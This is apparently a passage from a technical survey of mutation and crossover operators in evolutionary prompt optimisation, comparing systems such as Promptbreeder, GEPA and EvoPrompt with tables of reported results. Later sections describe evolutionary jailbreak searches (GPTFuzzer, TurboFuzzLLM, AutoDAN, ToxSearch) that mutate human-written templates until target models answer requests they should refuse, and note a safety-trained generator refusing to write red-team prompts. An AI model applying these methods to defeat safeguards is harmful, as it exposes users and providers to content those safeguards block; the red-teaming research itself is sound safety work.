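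Fernando and colleagues counted how often an offspring scored higher than its parent on the GSM8K problems:

| Operator | Offspring better than parent |
|---|---|
| New mutation instruction | 42% |
| List of the best prompts in a lineage | 26% |
| Rewritten mutation instruction | 23% |
| Ranked list of the population | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation | 12% |
| Unranked list of the population | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian mutation | 6.3% |

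These rates are hard to interpret because each prompt is scored on a random batch of 100 questions. If a prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, an exact copy tested on a fresh batch will score strictly higher about 46% of the time by chance, or somewhat less often if the parent survived because of a lucky batch. An operator that changed nothing could therefore come near the top of the table. The low rates are more informative because they suggest that most offspring of those operators really were worse than their parents.

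An operator with a low success rate can still be useful, as ablations on hate-speech detection show. Fernando and colleagues replaced the problem description with the uninformative "Solve the Problem", and the full system still reached 81.6%. Without Lamarckian mutation it reached only 64.6%, lower than the 68.7% it reached with hypermutation and both sources of variety in the starting population all removed. Lamarckian mutation let the model infer the task from solved examples, while the other operators gave it almost no information about the task. Lamarckian mutation had the lowest success rate on GSM8K, where the problem description already instructed the model to solve a mathematics problem.

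In further ablations, with a population of 10 and 200 evaluations, removing any one of the system's self-modifying parts usually lowered fitness. The most valuable part on every dataset was the varied rewriting of the problem description before evolution began. However, on GSM8K, starting with randomly chosen mutation instructions was worse than starting with a single standard one.

### Diagnosing failures before rewriting

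A score of 0.80 shows that the target model misclassified four of the twenty film reviews, but not which ones or why. Reflective mutation gives the generator this information. Suppose the target model labels "a triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry" as favourable. From the review, the wrong answer and any reasoning behind it, the generator infers that the instruction should mention sarcasm and writes "Read the film review, allowing for sarcasm, and decide whether the writer liked the film."

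GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, is built around this operator. It records the target system's runs, including its reasoning and tool calls such as searches. The generator reads these records, describes the problems it finds and proposes a new prompt, which GEPA then tests. The system already has to run the tasks to score a prompt, so collecting the records takes little extra computation, but they are much longer than a score.

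Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%, and by 12% on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. GEPA also reached a higher final score than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, after GRPO had made 24,000 attempts at the tasks. GEPA also includes a merge step, a form of crossover that combines complementary lessons from prompts that do best on different examples. These comparisons are between whole systems with different selection rules, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from reflection.

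Cui and colleagues compared the operators themselves, running each 100 times from four kinds of starting point. In their version of reflective mutation, an "examiner" finds cases where a prompt fails and suggests improvements, and an "improver" rewrites the prompt. Reflective mutation needed fewer rounds than paraphrase to bring a prompt to the best version it could reach, but a single application was less likely to raise the score, and it required twice as many calls. Perhaps a diagnosis leads to a larger change, which helps more when it is right and does more damage when it is wrong. Cui and colleagues use reflection early in the search and paraphrase at the end, when the prompts are already good.

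*ReflectivePrompt* (Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts with one another instead of reading individual failures. The generator writes hints based on the current parents, adds them to a longer-term summary of what has worked, and uses both in later crossovers and mutations. It also chooses what kind of change to make. On classification tasks with a small model, this raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 6.59% over the best earlier evolutionary method. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.96%. Zhuravlev and colleagues warn that weaker models may write less relevant hints, yet the smaller model gained more here, possibly because its starting prompts left more room for improvement.

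### What each kind of information costs

Chacón Sartori and colleagues divide the information that guides a generator into three channels. Numeric information measures how good a candidate is, symbolic information describes what it does in a form that software can check, and linguistic information explains in words what should change. A task description does not count if it stays the same throughout the search.

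| Channel | Example for the film prompt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | The parent's score of 0.80 | Few extra tokens, but the generator has to guess the reason for the score |
| Symbolic | The code that compares the target model's answers with the labels | Software to parse it, and a safe place to run it |
| Linguistic | A note that the target model misread sarcastic praise | Often an extra call to write it, and no automatic check that it is true |

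Most systems mix the channels. GEPA, for instance, writes its diagnoses in words but still needs scores to choose parents. To find out which channel matters in a given system, Chacón Sartori and colleagues recommend removing one at a time and comparing the offspring. Another drawback they describe, which the history in EvoTox illustrates, is that language models often use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information at either end.

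They consider it unresolved whether richer information improves results, and think the answer depends on the task. The mixed results from EvoTox and Promptbreeder fit that view.

### Refusals, copies and stock phrases

Some offspring are invalid because of how the generator was trained. In red teaming, a safety-trained generator may refuse to write a prompt that could provoke a harmful reply, even for testing. Corbo and colleagues compared using an uncensored generator with having each target model rewrite its own prompts. The uncensored generator led to higher toxicity scores, with a medium effect size, but the generators also differed in other ways, so safety training may explain only part of the gap. Larger generators did not necessarily do better.

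A near-copy of the parent passes most format checks but adds nothing to the search. When Fernando and colleagues listed prompts with their fitness, the generator did not seem to interpret the numbers correctly and often copied an entry. They removed the numbers and dropped any prompt whose embedding was more than 0.95 similar to that of another on the list. In the ranked list, they put the best prompt last but labeled the order as descending, because with the correct label, the generator's new prompts were too similar to the last entry.

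A language model's stock phrasing makes offspring of different parents resemble one another. Chacón Sartori and colleagues point out that this happens before selection, because training gives a model preferred ways of putting things. An evolutionary algorithm normally loses diversity by discarding candidates, but here the candidates may lack it from the start. Promptbreeder's results include clear cases, such as one of its best prompts for simple arithmetic, which repeats the problem description word for word and adds "Let's think step by step", a phrase from the starting list.

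Raising the temperature is the obvious way to make a model's mutations more varied. Promptbreeder starts with temperatures between 1.0 and 2.0 and lets them evolve. When the search gets stuck, it can also add variety by putting a string of random characters at the start of the generator's prompt. Both methods risk producing more unusable replies.

### Checking each step

A language model is more likely to skip part of a complicated instruction. Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues therefore split each operator into separate calls in *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (2025). They tested this on two operators from EvoPrompt. The genetic operator combines two prompts and then mutates the result, so they split it into two steps. The differential evolution operator needed four steps because it finds the differences between two prompts, changes them and works them into further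 prompts.

After each step, a judge model decides whether the reply follows the instruction. If it doesn't, the generator tries again, up to three times, and then the search continues with the last reply. The judge checks only this, so it can approve a reply that makes a poor prompt. It can still save a lot of computation, because fully testing one prompt took up to 200 calls to the target model.

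Grießhaber and colleagues ran this on ten tasks, with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as generator, judge and target. The table gives the average gain in score.

| Change | Genetic operator | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps, no judge | +0.68 | +1.20 |
| Judge, single step | +0.65 | +0.34 |
| Separate steps and judge | +1.65 | +2.07 |

The last row adds the reported gain from separate steps to the further gain from judging them. For differential evolution, adding the judge raised the score by 0.34 points when it assessed everything at once and by 0.87 when it checked one step at a time. This supports the idea that short instructions are easier to follow and to check. However, the gains are modest, and every comparison includes at least one task on which the score fell. If the same model generates and judges, it may also overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

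People can do the checking instead. The researchers read the generator's replies, clarified the instructions and improved the examples. Two rounds of this raised differential evolution's score by 1.67 points on average, and one round raised the genetic operator's score by 0.75 points. Combining the judge with human corrections did not consistently help.

### Asking for a change of a given size

In classical mutation, the designer can set a rate, such as the probability of flipping each bit. With a language model, the nearest equivalent is an instruction to change a stated share of the text. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (2024) presents increasingly strict versions of this instruction for mutating computer programs. The simplest gives only a percentage. Stricter versions state that the rate is mandatory and explain that in a program of 100 lines, x% means x lines. The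 strictest also gives the number of lines to change in the program at hand. Code can then count the changed lines and compare them with the request.

*Optimizing Photonic Structures with Large Language Model Driven Algorithm Discovery* (2025) uses an instruction of this kind and draws the percentage from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that most changes are small and a few are very large. But the printed instruction limits the change to the smaller of the calculated number of lines and 1, presumably a mistake for the larger. For a program of 200 lines and a rate of 10%, one sentence tells the generator to change 20 lines and another allows at most one. A search could run for a long time without revealing such a contradiction, because the generator would still return working programs.

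The same test can be applied to sentences by counting words instead of lines, but the share of changed words is a poor measure of step size. The paraphrase in the table of film instructions makes six word edits to a twelve-word sentence, a 50% change, without changing the target model's task. Replacing only "liked" with "directed" changes 8% of the words and gives the model a different task.

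## What can crossover combine when the parents are texts?

Suppose one lineage of film-review prompts has acquired the advice to allow for sarcasm, and another the advice to ignore plot summaries. Mutation alone can produce a prompt with both only if one lineage acquires each in turn. Crossover can combine them in one step, which is a main reason for keeping a population of texts instead of improving just one.

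Crossover between prompts works only if each piece of advice still helps in the child prompt. "Answer yes or no" is useful after "Did the writer like the film?" but does harm in a prompt that asks for the label "favourable" or "unfavourable". In a bit string each position is a part, but in a text a part could be a word, a phrase, a sentence or an idea spread over a paragraph. The designer has to choose one of these or let a language model choose.

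### Five operators and one pair of parents

These two prompts each have something that the other lacks:

> Parent 1: You will read a film review. Allow for sarcasm. Decide whether the writer liked the film.

> Parent 2: Here is a review from a newspaper. Ignore any summary of the plot. Answer with one word, favourable or unfavourable.

The offspring in the table are invented, but each follows the procedure of a real operator.

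| Operator | Possible offspring |
|---|---|
| Cut both parents after the eighth word and join | You will read a film review. Allow for any summary of the plot. Answer with one word, favourable or unfavourable. |
| Take each sentence from either parent | You will read a film review. Ignore any summary of the plot. Decide whether the writer liked the film. |
| Keep pairs of similar sentences | You will read a film review. Here is a review from a newspaper. |
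| Ask a model to fuse the parents | Read the film review, allowing for sarcasm and ignoring any summary of the plot. Answer with one word, favourable or unfavourable. |
| Show a model the parents as a list to continue | This is a review of a new film. Watch for faint praise. Say whether the critic recommends it. |

### Moving phrases and sentences

The cut in the first row happens to produce a grammatical text, but it changes "Ignore any summary" to "Allow for any summary" and drops the advice about sarcasm. Most cuts at random words do more visible damage.

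*Plum* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2023) uses a parser to split the seed prompt into phrases. The search then treats the prompt as a list of phrases and cuts only between them. Crossover divides each parent at a random point, picks one of the two pieces from each parent at random, and joins them. If either piece is equally likely to be picked and the two choices are independent, half of all offspring consist of two beginnings or two ends. Because the whole search starts from a single seed, the parents are related, and their pieces should fit together better than pieces of unrelated prompts.

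Another method in Plum, based on harmony search, can use more than two parents. It builds a new prompt from a fixed number of segments, each copied from the same position in a randomly chosen earlier prompt. This copying resembles the word-by-word crossover in the 2018 attack on classifiers, but with longer pieces. The method then edits each segment with a small probability. Pan and colleagues report that it gave better results than their other methods while making far fewer calls to the model.

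Whole sentences still make sense after being moved to another text more often than fragments do, although a sentence that begins with "it" or "then" may lose its meaning. Shelar and Desell describe AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack on language models, as a hierarchical genetic algorithm with crossover between both sentences and paragraphs. In a long prompt for a harmless task, exchanging paragraphs could move a whole set of worked examples from one parent to the other, while exchanging sentences could replace a single rule.

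The second row of the table shows a limit of exchange. The advice about sarcasm and the advice about plots are each the second sentence of their parent, so an operator that fills each place from one parent can keep only one of them. A different operator could keep both, but then prompts would tend to grow with every crossover.

### Pairing similar sentences

ToxSearch, the red-teaming system by Shelar and Desell, has a crossover operator that combines sentences on related subjects. It splits both parents into sentences and computes an embedding of each. It compares every sentence of one parent with every sentence of the other using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. The operator combines pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5 into the offspring.

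In one published example, the parents are two harmless questions, one about using game theory to control commercial propositions and one about using it to avoid being manipulated in a business deal. The offspring is the first question followed by the second, because the operator can do little else when each parent has only one sentence.

This design favours sentences that overlap in meaning. In the film example, the two openings are the most similar pair, and they give almost the same information. The advice about sarcasm and the advice about plots are worth combining because they differ, but that difference may also put them below the threshold. A lower threshold would admit them, along with unrelated sentences. The similarity score measures whether two sentences are about the same subject, not whether either of them helps.

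### Letting a model decide what the parts are

The second crossover operator in ToxSearch prompts the generator model to "fuse the essence" of two parents. The generator can take an idea from one sentence and attach it to another, fix a pronoun, or drop a repetition. It can produce the offspring in the fourth row of the table, which keeps every useful part of both parents and is shorter than the two together.

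The designer gives up control in return. Code that moves sentences can record which parent each one came from, but a fused text has no such record. The generator may follow one parent closely and take nothing from the other, or fill gaps with advice that neither parent contained.

### Language model crossover

Meyerson and colleagues leave out the instruction to combine. They write the parents one below the other, pass this list to a language model, and treat the lines that the model adds as offspring. The models in their experiments had learned to predict the next token of a text, and the likeliest continuation of a list is another item of the same kind. With φ for the step that writes the parents as a list and ψ for the step that splits the output into candidates, the operator is

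LMX(x₁, …, x_k) = ψ(LLM(φ([x₁, …, x_k]))).

The model has to infer what the parents have in common. In a test with strings of six binary digits, the share of valid offspring approached 100% as the number of parents grew. The model produced the most new strings with four parents. With five, it copied a parent more often.

Meyerson and colleagues compare their operator to an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which measures how common each feature is among the selected parents and draws offspring with the same frequencies. If three of four parent bit strings have a 1 in the first position, an offspring gets a 1 there with probability 3/4. On six-bit strings, the language model's probabilities moved closer to these frequencies as the list of parents grew.

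If prompts behave in the same way, the operator is poor at combining rare strengths. Suppose one of three parents contains advice to allow for sarcasm and another contains advice to ignore plot summaries. An offspring that draws each feature independently from a random parent has both with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, while anything all three parents share is almost certain to survive. The fifth offspring in the table, for example, has the form of its parents but contains neither piece of advice.

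The order of the parents in the list also affects the offspring. When Meyerson and colleagues sorted bit strings from fewest ones to most, the offspring tended to have more ones than when they sorted the same parents in reverse. A search can therefore push the model towards better offspring by listing the parents from worst to best, without showing it any scores.

In one experiment, the operator rewrote gloomy quotations to make them positive while keeping them as close as possible to the originals. The search kept the most positive sentence found at each of 30 distances from the seed and drew three of these as parents each time. With 2,500 evaluations, it did significantly better on all three quotations than a control that generated every offspring from the original seeds. Some offspring still broke off mid-sentence, and far from the seed the search often settled on one cheerful sentence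 repeated several times.

Another experiment compared language model crossover with one-point crossover, which cuts the parent texts and joins the pieces. The texts were prompts for an image generator, and fitness was how red, green or blue the image was. Image generators tolerate broken grammar, so one-point crossover had a realistic chance of doing well. Language model crossover did clearly better, but only when the list of parents began with a line describing the task. Without that line, the two operators' results were statistically similar. The advantage therefore seems to come more from telling the model the goal of the search than from a better way of combining parents.

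### EvoPrompt's genetic version

EvoPrompt, by Guo and colleagues, gives the generator two parents and written steps to follow. In the genetic version, the generator uses one reply to cross the two prompts and then mutate the result. An example of the procedure comes before the parents. The system tests only the final prompt, so the results don't show whether the intermediate one was better.

In a conference poster about the system, *Connecting Large Language Models with Evolutionary Algorithms Yields Powerful Prompt Optimizers*, Guo, Wang and colleagues print a complete reply for each version. For the genetic version, the first parent tells the model it is a "categorizer" whose mission is to find out whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. The second tells the model to choose a label from a list, "negative" or "positive", and return only the label.

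1. Crossover keeps the "mission" from the first parent and the list of labels from the second. The request to return only the label disappears.
2. Mutation then removes the mission and changes "provided text" to "given sentence". The final prompt asks the model to determine the sentiment of the sentence and assign a label from the list.

Almost everything in the final prompt was already in the second parent. A paraphrase of that parent alone could have produced much the same text. The example shows that a crossover operator can produce a text without combining much from its parents, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

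### The differential-evolution version

Differential evolution is a search method for lists of numbers. To improve a candidate x, it takes three other candidates a, b and c and computes

y = a + F(b − c),

where F is a fixed number that scales the difference. The new candidate then takes each of its numbers from either x or y, and replaces x if it scores higher. Suppose b = (3, 5), c = (3, 1) and F = 0.5. The difference is (0, 4), which shrinks to (0, 2). Adding it to a = (2, 6) gives y = (2, 8). The first number in a stays as it was because b and c agree on it.

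Guo and colleagues carry this idea over to text. The population holds the best prompts found so far, so they reason that anything two of its members share probably helps, and that the search should change only what differs. For a they use the best prompt in the population. The poster's example goes through these steps:

| Step | In numbers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Find what differs between two prompts | b − c | "tweet" in one, "sentence" in the other; "Categorize" in one, "Carry out sentiment analysis" in the other |
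| Change those parts | F(b − c) | "tweet" becomes "review"; "Categorize" becomes "Analyze" |
| Work them into the best prompt | a + F(b − c) | A prompt about classifying sentences from product reviews now asks the model to analyse each review |
| Cross the result with the prompt due for replacement | Choose from x or y | The offspring opens like the old prompt and continues like the new one |

The analogy with arithmetic is loose. With numbers, b − c has a direction and a size, and F controls how far the search moves. Nothing in the reply corresponds to subtracting "sentence" from "tweet", and no setting corresponds to F. The generator mainly uses the two differing prompts to find places to change. It also changed the task slightly, since the best prompt and the old one were both about sentences from reviews, but the offspring is about whole reviews.

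The reason for keeping shared parts is also doubtful. Two prompts may share a phrase because they descend from the same seed, whether or not the phrase helps.

### Comparing the two versions

Guo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the generator for both versions. The target model in the table is Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters, except in the last row, where GPT-3.5 is also the target.

| Task | Genetic version | Differential evolution |
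|---|---|---|
| Classification, average of 7 datasets | 76.25 | 77.05 |
| Telling subjective from objective sentences (one of the 7) | 70.55 | 75.55 |
| Average of the other 6 | 77.20 | 77.30 |
| Summarising dialogues (overlap with a reference) | 38.46 | 39.46 |
| Simplifying sentences (SARI, a score for edits) | 46.43 | 46.21 |
| 23 difficult reasoning tasks | 74.18 | 75.03 |

Differential evolution has the best average for classification almost entirely because of one dataset, where results also varied a good deal between runs (standard deviations of 2.58 and 2.26 over three runs). The seeds for this task were weak, and Guo and colleagues suggest that differential evolution recovers better from a poor start. A separate test on five-level film ratings is consistent with this. With the ten worst available prompts as seeds, differential evolution reached 48.64 and the genetic version 47.80.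 With good seeds and variations of them, the two were practically equal.

Differential evolution also produced longer prompts than the genetic version and introduced more new words late in the search. It used slightly more tokens and took 11 generations to level off on the film ratings, compared with 7 for the genetic version.

The genetic and differential evolution versions differ in more than their operators. In differential evolution, each offspring competes only with the prompt it would replace, so weaker prompts can survive longer. Differential evolution also uses the best prompt to create every offspring, whereas the genetic version may choose two others as parents. The comparison cannot show which of these differences matters.

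Two changes to the differential-evolution operator each lowered accuracy on the subjectivity dataset from 75.55 to about 70, the level of the genetic version. Accuracy was 69.87 when the generator could change everything in the two prompts instead of only their differences, and 69.82 when a random member of the population replaced the best prompt. On sentence simplification, the same changes lowered the score by less than half a point.

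Some of the winning prompts are hard to explain as collections of useful parts. The best prompt for sorting questions by the type of answer they need lists some of the categories as inputs and others as outputs, followed by a request for answers that are "understandable for non-native English speakers". It describes the task wrongly, yet it scored 68.0, while a clear handwritten instruction scored 50.6. If a person can't tell which words in such a prompt improve its score, an instruction to combine the good parts of two prompts gives the generator little guidance.

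### Choosing parts by their results

None of the operators so far checks which part of a parent produced its score. A single average would not be enough to tell, but scores on individual problems give some indication. GEPA's merge step uses these per-problem scores, and so does the crossover operator in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026).

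The E-SPL method evolves system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights at the same time. A system prompt here is a list of principles, each with a target length of at most 32 words. A principle might recommend a method for a certain type of mathematics problem. Crossover can treat each principle as a part, because a principle can usually move to another list without losing its meaning.

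An invented example shows how the crossover works. A model uses each of three prompts to judge four film reviews five times, and the table gives the number of correct answers.

| Review | Prompt P | Prompt Q (allow for sarcasm) | Prompt R (ignore the plot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sarcastic praise | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Long plot summary | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed verdict | 5 | 1 | 3 |
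| Total | 13 | 12 | 12 |

P has the highest total, so it becomes the basis of the offspring. The program lists the reviews on which each prompt did best. A language model reads these lists, looks for principles that could explain the wins, and proposes edits to P. Here it would add the advice about sarcasm from Q and the advice about plots from R. The model is also instructed to keep the principles behind P's own wins. The attempts come from the reinforcement learning already running, so crossover needs no further tests of the parents.

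With so few attempts, many wins are due to chance. If two prompts each solve a problem 60% of the time, five attempts with each will give them different scores about 75% of the time. Zhang, Chen and Stadie therefore prompt the model to judge whether a principle really explains a win. Its judgment is still a guess, because no one has tested the parent with that principle removed.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie then compared E-SPL with and without crossover on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The figures are success rates in percent.

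| Method | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 50.0 | 38.8 |
| With mutation | 51.6 | 45.1 |
| With mutation and crossover | 52.7 | 44.5 |

Adding crossover raised one result by 1.1 points and lowered the other by 0.6. Three runs of the full method on BeyondAIME averaged 44.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the two versions comparable and credit the gains to evolution as a whole. The comparison is also a weak test of crossover, because the method applies it in addition to mutation with a probability of 20% per round, so only about one offspring in six comes from crossover.

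### Would a random partner do as well?

Crossover usually changes a parent more than mutation does, and a large change sometimes helps regardless of where the new material comes from. In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (1995), Jones warned that crossover can look useful even when large mutations could match or exceed its gains. A search that could do as well with large mutations would not need a population.

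To test whether crossover passes anything useful between members of the population, researchers replace one parent with a randomly created individual and leave everything else unchanged. This is called the headless chicken test. For bit strings, the random parent is a string of random bits, so a typical crossover fills about half of the offspring with random material. If the search does just as well, the original crossover was not passing anything useful between members.

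For text, the result depends on what "random" means. A string of random words would be too easy to beat. The table lists some possible partners for Parent 1 and what it would mean if a real partner from the population did better than each one.

| Substitute partner | What a win for the real partner would mean |
|---|---|
| Random words | The partner has to be readable |
| A fluent instruction for another task | The partner has to concern the task |
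| A new instruction for the same task, which has been through no selection | Selection has put something useful into the partner |
| A copy of Parent 1 | A second text adds something that rewriting the first does not |

The new instruction for the same task comes closest to what Jones intended. It is as fluent and relevant as a real partner, and differs only in that it has not been through selection. The copy matters when a language model combines the parents, because the model might ignore the partner and improve Parent 1 by itself.

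The simplest way to test crossover on text is to remove it and keep mutation, as Zhang, Chen and Stadie did. Pan and colleagues also built two versions of their genetic algorithm, one with mutation only and one with both operators. They expected the version with crossover to explore more widely but need more evaluations, which is a reason to compare the two using the same number of evaluations. This kind of comparison can show that crossover adds something to mutation, but not whether the gain comes from the second parent or from making a larger change. The 2018 attack is even harder to interpret because its baseline had neither crossover nor a population.

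Meyerson and colleagues evolved Python programs that build simulated walking robots, with one, two or three parents in the list, and ran 10,000 steps for each setting. More parents generally led to a wider variety of working robots. This could be evidence for crossover, since the operator is a form of mutation when there is only one parent, but extra parents also give the model examples of the format the next item should have. When the list did not end with the first line of a new program, a single parent produced no valid offspring. Adding a random but valid program as an extra parent might have helped nearly as much as adding a selected one.

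In the same study, the experiment with gloomy quotations compared drawing three partner sentences from anywhere in the collection with drawing three that lay at similar distances from the seed. The choice of method made a significant difference for only one of the three quotations.

The closest approach to Jones's test is in the experiments with EvoPrompt's differential evolution. Besides replacing the best prompt with a random member of the population, Guo and colleagues tried leaving it out altogether:

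| Third prompt | Subjectivity | Simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the population | 75.55 | 46.21 |
| Random member of the population | 69.82 | 45.89 |
| None | 69.07 | 45.90 |

Using a random member of the population as the third prompt was hardly better than using no third prompt on one task, and no better on the other. Using the best prompt did help, at least on the first task. The best prompt may contain good parts for the offspring to inherit, or the search may do better when it stays close to its best text, which mutating that text would achieve without crossover. Even the random member had survived selection, so it was a stronger partner than Jones's test requires.

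None of these comparisons replaces the second parent with an unselected text, so his question remains open for prompts. The experiment would be simple to set up in the genetic version of EvoPrompt by replacing the second parent with a newly written instruction and keeping the generator, steps and number of offspring the same. With 10 prompts, 10 generations and 200 test examples, each run takes 10 × 10 × 200 = 20,000 single-example evaluations, so three runs would take 60,000.

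The comparison should use the best prompt at the end of the search, because scores of individual offspring can be misleading. Shelar and Desell, for instance, compare a crossover offspring's score with the average of its two parents' scores. By that measure, an offspring that scores 0.82 counts as an improvement on parents that score 0.70 and 0.90, even though the second parent is better.

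## What changes when the operators act on templates and plans instead of wording?

In the film-review examples, the review always came after the instruction, so an operator could rewrite the whole instruction without touching the slot. Many templates have the slot in the middle of the text, where a rewrite can damage it. This one could belong to a tutoring program:

> You are a patient science teacher. A pupil asks: {question} Answer in two short sentences.

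Code replaces the template's {question} marker with a question such as "Why is the sky blue?" or "How do magnets work?", and the operators change only the text around the marker. If a judge finds 14 of 20 answers correct and short enough, the template has a fitness of 0.70.

Testing a template on many questions measures its fitness more reliably than ToxSearch's single test of each prompt. A template that works on half of all questions will score between 40% and 60% in about 96% of tests with 100 questions. However, at 100 questions per template, 50,000 calls to the target model are enough to test only 500 templates.

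### Keeping the slot intact

A usable offspring contains the marker exactly once, in a place where a question makes sense. These invented offspring of the teacher template all fail in some way:

| Offspring | Problem |
|---|---|
| You are a patient science teacher who answers pupils in two short sentences. | The slot is gone, so the target model never receives a question. |
| You are a patient science teacher. A pupil asks why the sky is blue. Answer in two short sentences. | The generator has filled the slot, so every test uses the same question. |
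| You are a patient science teacher. A pupil asks: {pupil's question} Answer in two short sentences. | The marker has changed, and the code can't find it. |
| You are a patient science teacher. Explain {question} to a pupil in two short sentences. | The slot survives, but "Explain Why is the sky blue? to a pupil" is not a sentence. |
| Of course! What would you like to know about science? | The generator has followed the template instead of rewriting it. |

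Counting the marker requires no calls to the target model and catches every failure here except the fourth. Without this check, the second offspring could harm a search the most. The target model would answer the same easy question 20 times, and a judge that looks only for correct, short replies might give the template a perfect score.

Another solution is to use operators that cannot delete a slot, as Feng and colleagues do in their system for program code. The template "This {code} is {answer}" has one slot for the code and one for the model's answer. The system splits the text at the code slot into two parts. Crossover with "The code {code} works {answer}" can exchange the first parts, giving "The code {code} is {answer}" and "This {code} works {answer}". Mutation adds or removes words on either side of the code slot, or rearranges the parts and the slots.

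The rearranging operator was one of the most important. Without it, accuracy at finding defects fell almost to the level of using no prompt. The better templates tended to have both slots at the end. This suggests that an operator should be able to move slots as well as preserve them. However, the models were small and the templates had at most five words, so the result may not hold for longer prompts.

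### GPTFuzzer's five operators

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) brought template mutation into red teaming. It is named after fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs until something breaks. Each template has a slot for a request that the target model should refuse, and the template succeeds if the model answers anyway. The seeds were 77 templates people had written and shared online.

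In each round, GPTFuzzer picks a template, applies one of five operators, and tests the offspring on 100 questions. A classifier judges the replies. The offspring joins the population if it succeeds on at least one question, so even a template with a true success rate of 1% would join about 63% of the time.

Applied to the teacher template, the operators might produce these offspring:

| Operator | Possible offspring |
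|---|---|
| Generate: same style, different content | You are a cheerful park ranger. A visitor asks: {question} Reply with one fact and one example. |
| Crossover: combine two templates | You are a science teacher with a newspaper column. A pupil asks: {question} Answer in two short sentences and add a surprising fact. |
| Expand: add three sentences at the front | It is the last lesson of the day. Rain is falling outside. The class is full of curiosity. You are a patient science teacher. A pupil asks: {question} Answer in two short sentences. |
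| Shorten: condense long sentences | You are a science teacher. Answer in two sentences: {question} |
| Rephrase: same meaning, different wording | A pupil has come to you, a patient science teacher, to ask: {question} Two short sentences will do for your answer. |

The instructions for generate, crossover, shorten and rephrase tell the generator twice to keep the marker, and also tell it not to follow the instructions inside the template. Expand doesn't need the warning about the marker, because the generator writes only the new sentences and code puts them in front of the old text.

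Yu and colleagues restricted expansion to the beginning of a template because generators were bad at inserting text into the middle. They graded 25 offspring per operator by hand, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for exactly as requested. ChatGPT averaged 0.23 and GPT-4 averaged 1.96 on insertion, but both averaged about 2.6 when adding text at the front. Current generators could probably handle insertion, so there is less reason for the restriction now.

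The researchers then ran the search against Llama-2-7B-Chat with one operator at a time. The first column of figures gives the share of the 100 questions on which the best template succeeded, and the second gives the share on which at least one of the best five did.

| Operators | Best template | Best five templates |
|---|---|---|
| None (human-written seeds) | 20% | 47% |
| Shorten | 23% | 49% |
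| Rephrase | 32% | 59% |
| Generate | 37% | 55% |
| Expand | 39% | 65% |
| Crossover | 47% | 72% |
| All five | 60% | 87% |

Crossover did best, while shortening alone hardly improved on the seeds. Yu and colleagues suggest that crossover benefits from combining two templates. But their crossover instruction also requires at least 100 words, and expansion always makes a template longer. The researchers suspect that longer templates worked better on aligned models, so length could explain part of the ranking.

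Using all five operators was clearly better than using any one of them, but the experiment never removed one operator while keeping the other four, so it doesn't show that the search needs all five. Small differences, such as the two questions separating generate and expand in the first column, also mean little because the results don't include the variation between repeated runs.

The search still worked when its seeds were poor. When it started only from templates that had failed on every question, its best template reached 53% and its best five reached 93%. A template with zero fitness can therefore be a useful parent.

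Rewriting without selection did much worse than GPTFuzzer. In tests on several models, five rewrites of the best seed did about as well as the human-written templates, and GPTFuzzer's five best templates beat both. But GPTFuzzer had tested hundreds of templates before the researchers picked those five, so the comparison also reflects its much larger budget.

Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023, and newer models have long since replaced it and GPTFuzzer's other targets. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, and the operators might also rank differently today.

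### Adding operators to GPTFuzzer

In *TurboFuzzLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the range of templates that GPTFuzzer explores "quite limited". They added five operators, new rules for choosing parents and operators, and ways to save queries. With a budget of 4,000 queries against GPT-4o, a later model that is also now outdated, GPTFuzzer got answers to 28% of 200 harmful requests, while TurboFuzzLLM got answers to 98%. These figures count a request as answered if any template works on it, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

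Without the five new operators, the rate fell from 98% to 54%. It fell further, to 31%, without a rule that drops a template after it fails on a tenth of the requests. Trying every template on all 200 requests would use up 4,000 queries after 20 templates, and even very good operators can't achieve much in 20 attempts.

Transfer mutation was the new operator the search depended on most, and removing it lowered the rate to 61%. It shows the generator a successful template next to the seed it evolved from. The generator works out what changed and makes the same change to another template. For example, if "Define this word: {word}" has evolved into "Define this word for a ten-year-old and give an example: {word}", the operator could add both features to the teacher template in one step, without repeating the mutations that produced them. Despite its name, transfer mutation is a form of crossover,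 since it draws on several texts.

### Evolving a list of choices

A search can also leave the writing to an ordinary program and evolve only a plan for the text. The plan is a short list of choices, often called a structured genome. For the teacher template, the designer might offer three menus:

- Role: science teacher, museum guide or older pupil
- Form: two sentences, a list or a short story
- Ending: an example, a question for the pupil, or nothing extra

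The genome (museum guide, short story, example) could produce the prompt "You are a museum guide. A visitor asks: {question} Answer with a short story and end with an example." Mutation replaces one choice, perhaps changing the story to a list. Crossover takes each choice from either parent. The classical operators work here because each position has a fixed role, as in a bit string. The program inserts the {question} slot, so no offspring can lose it.

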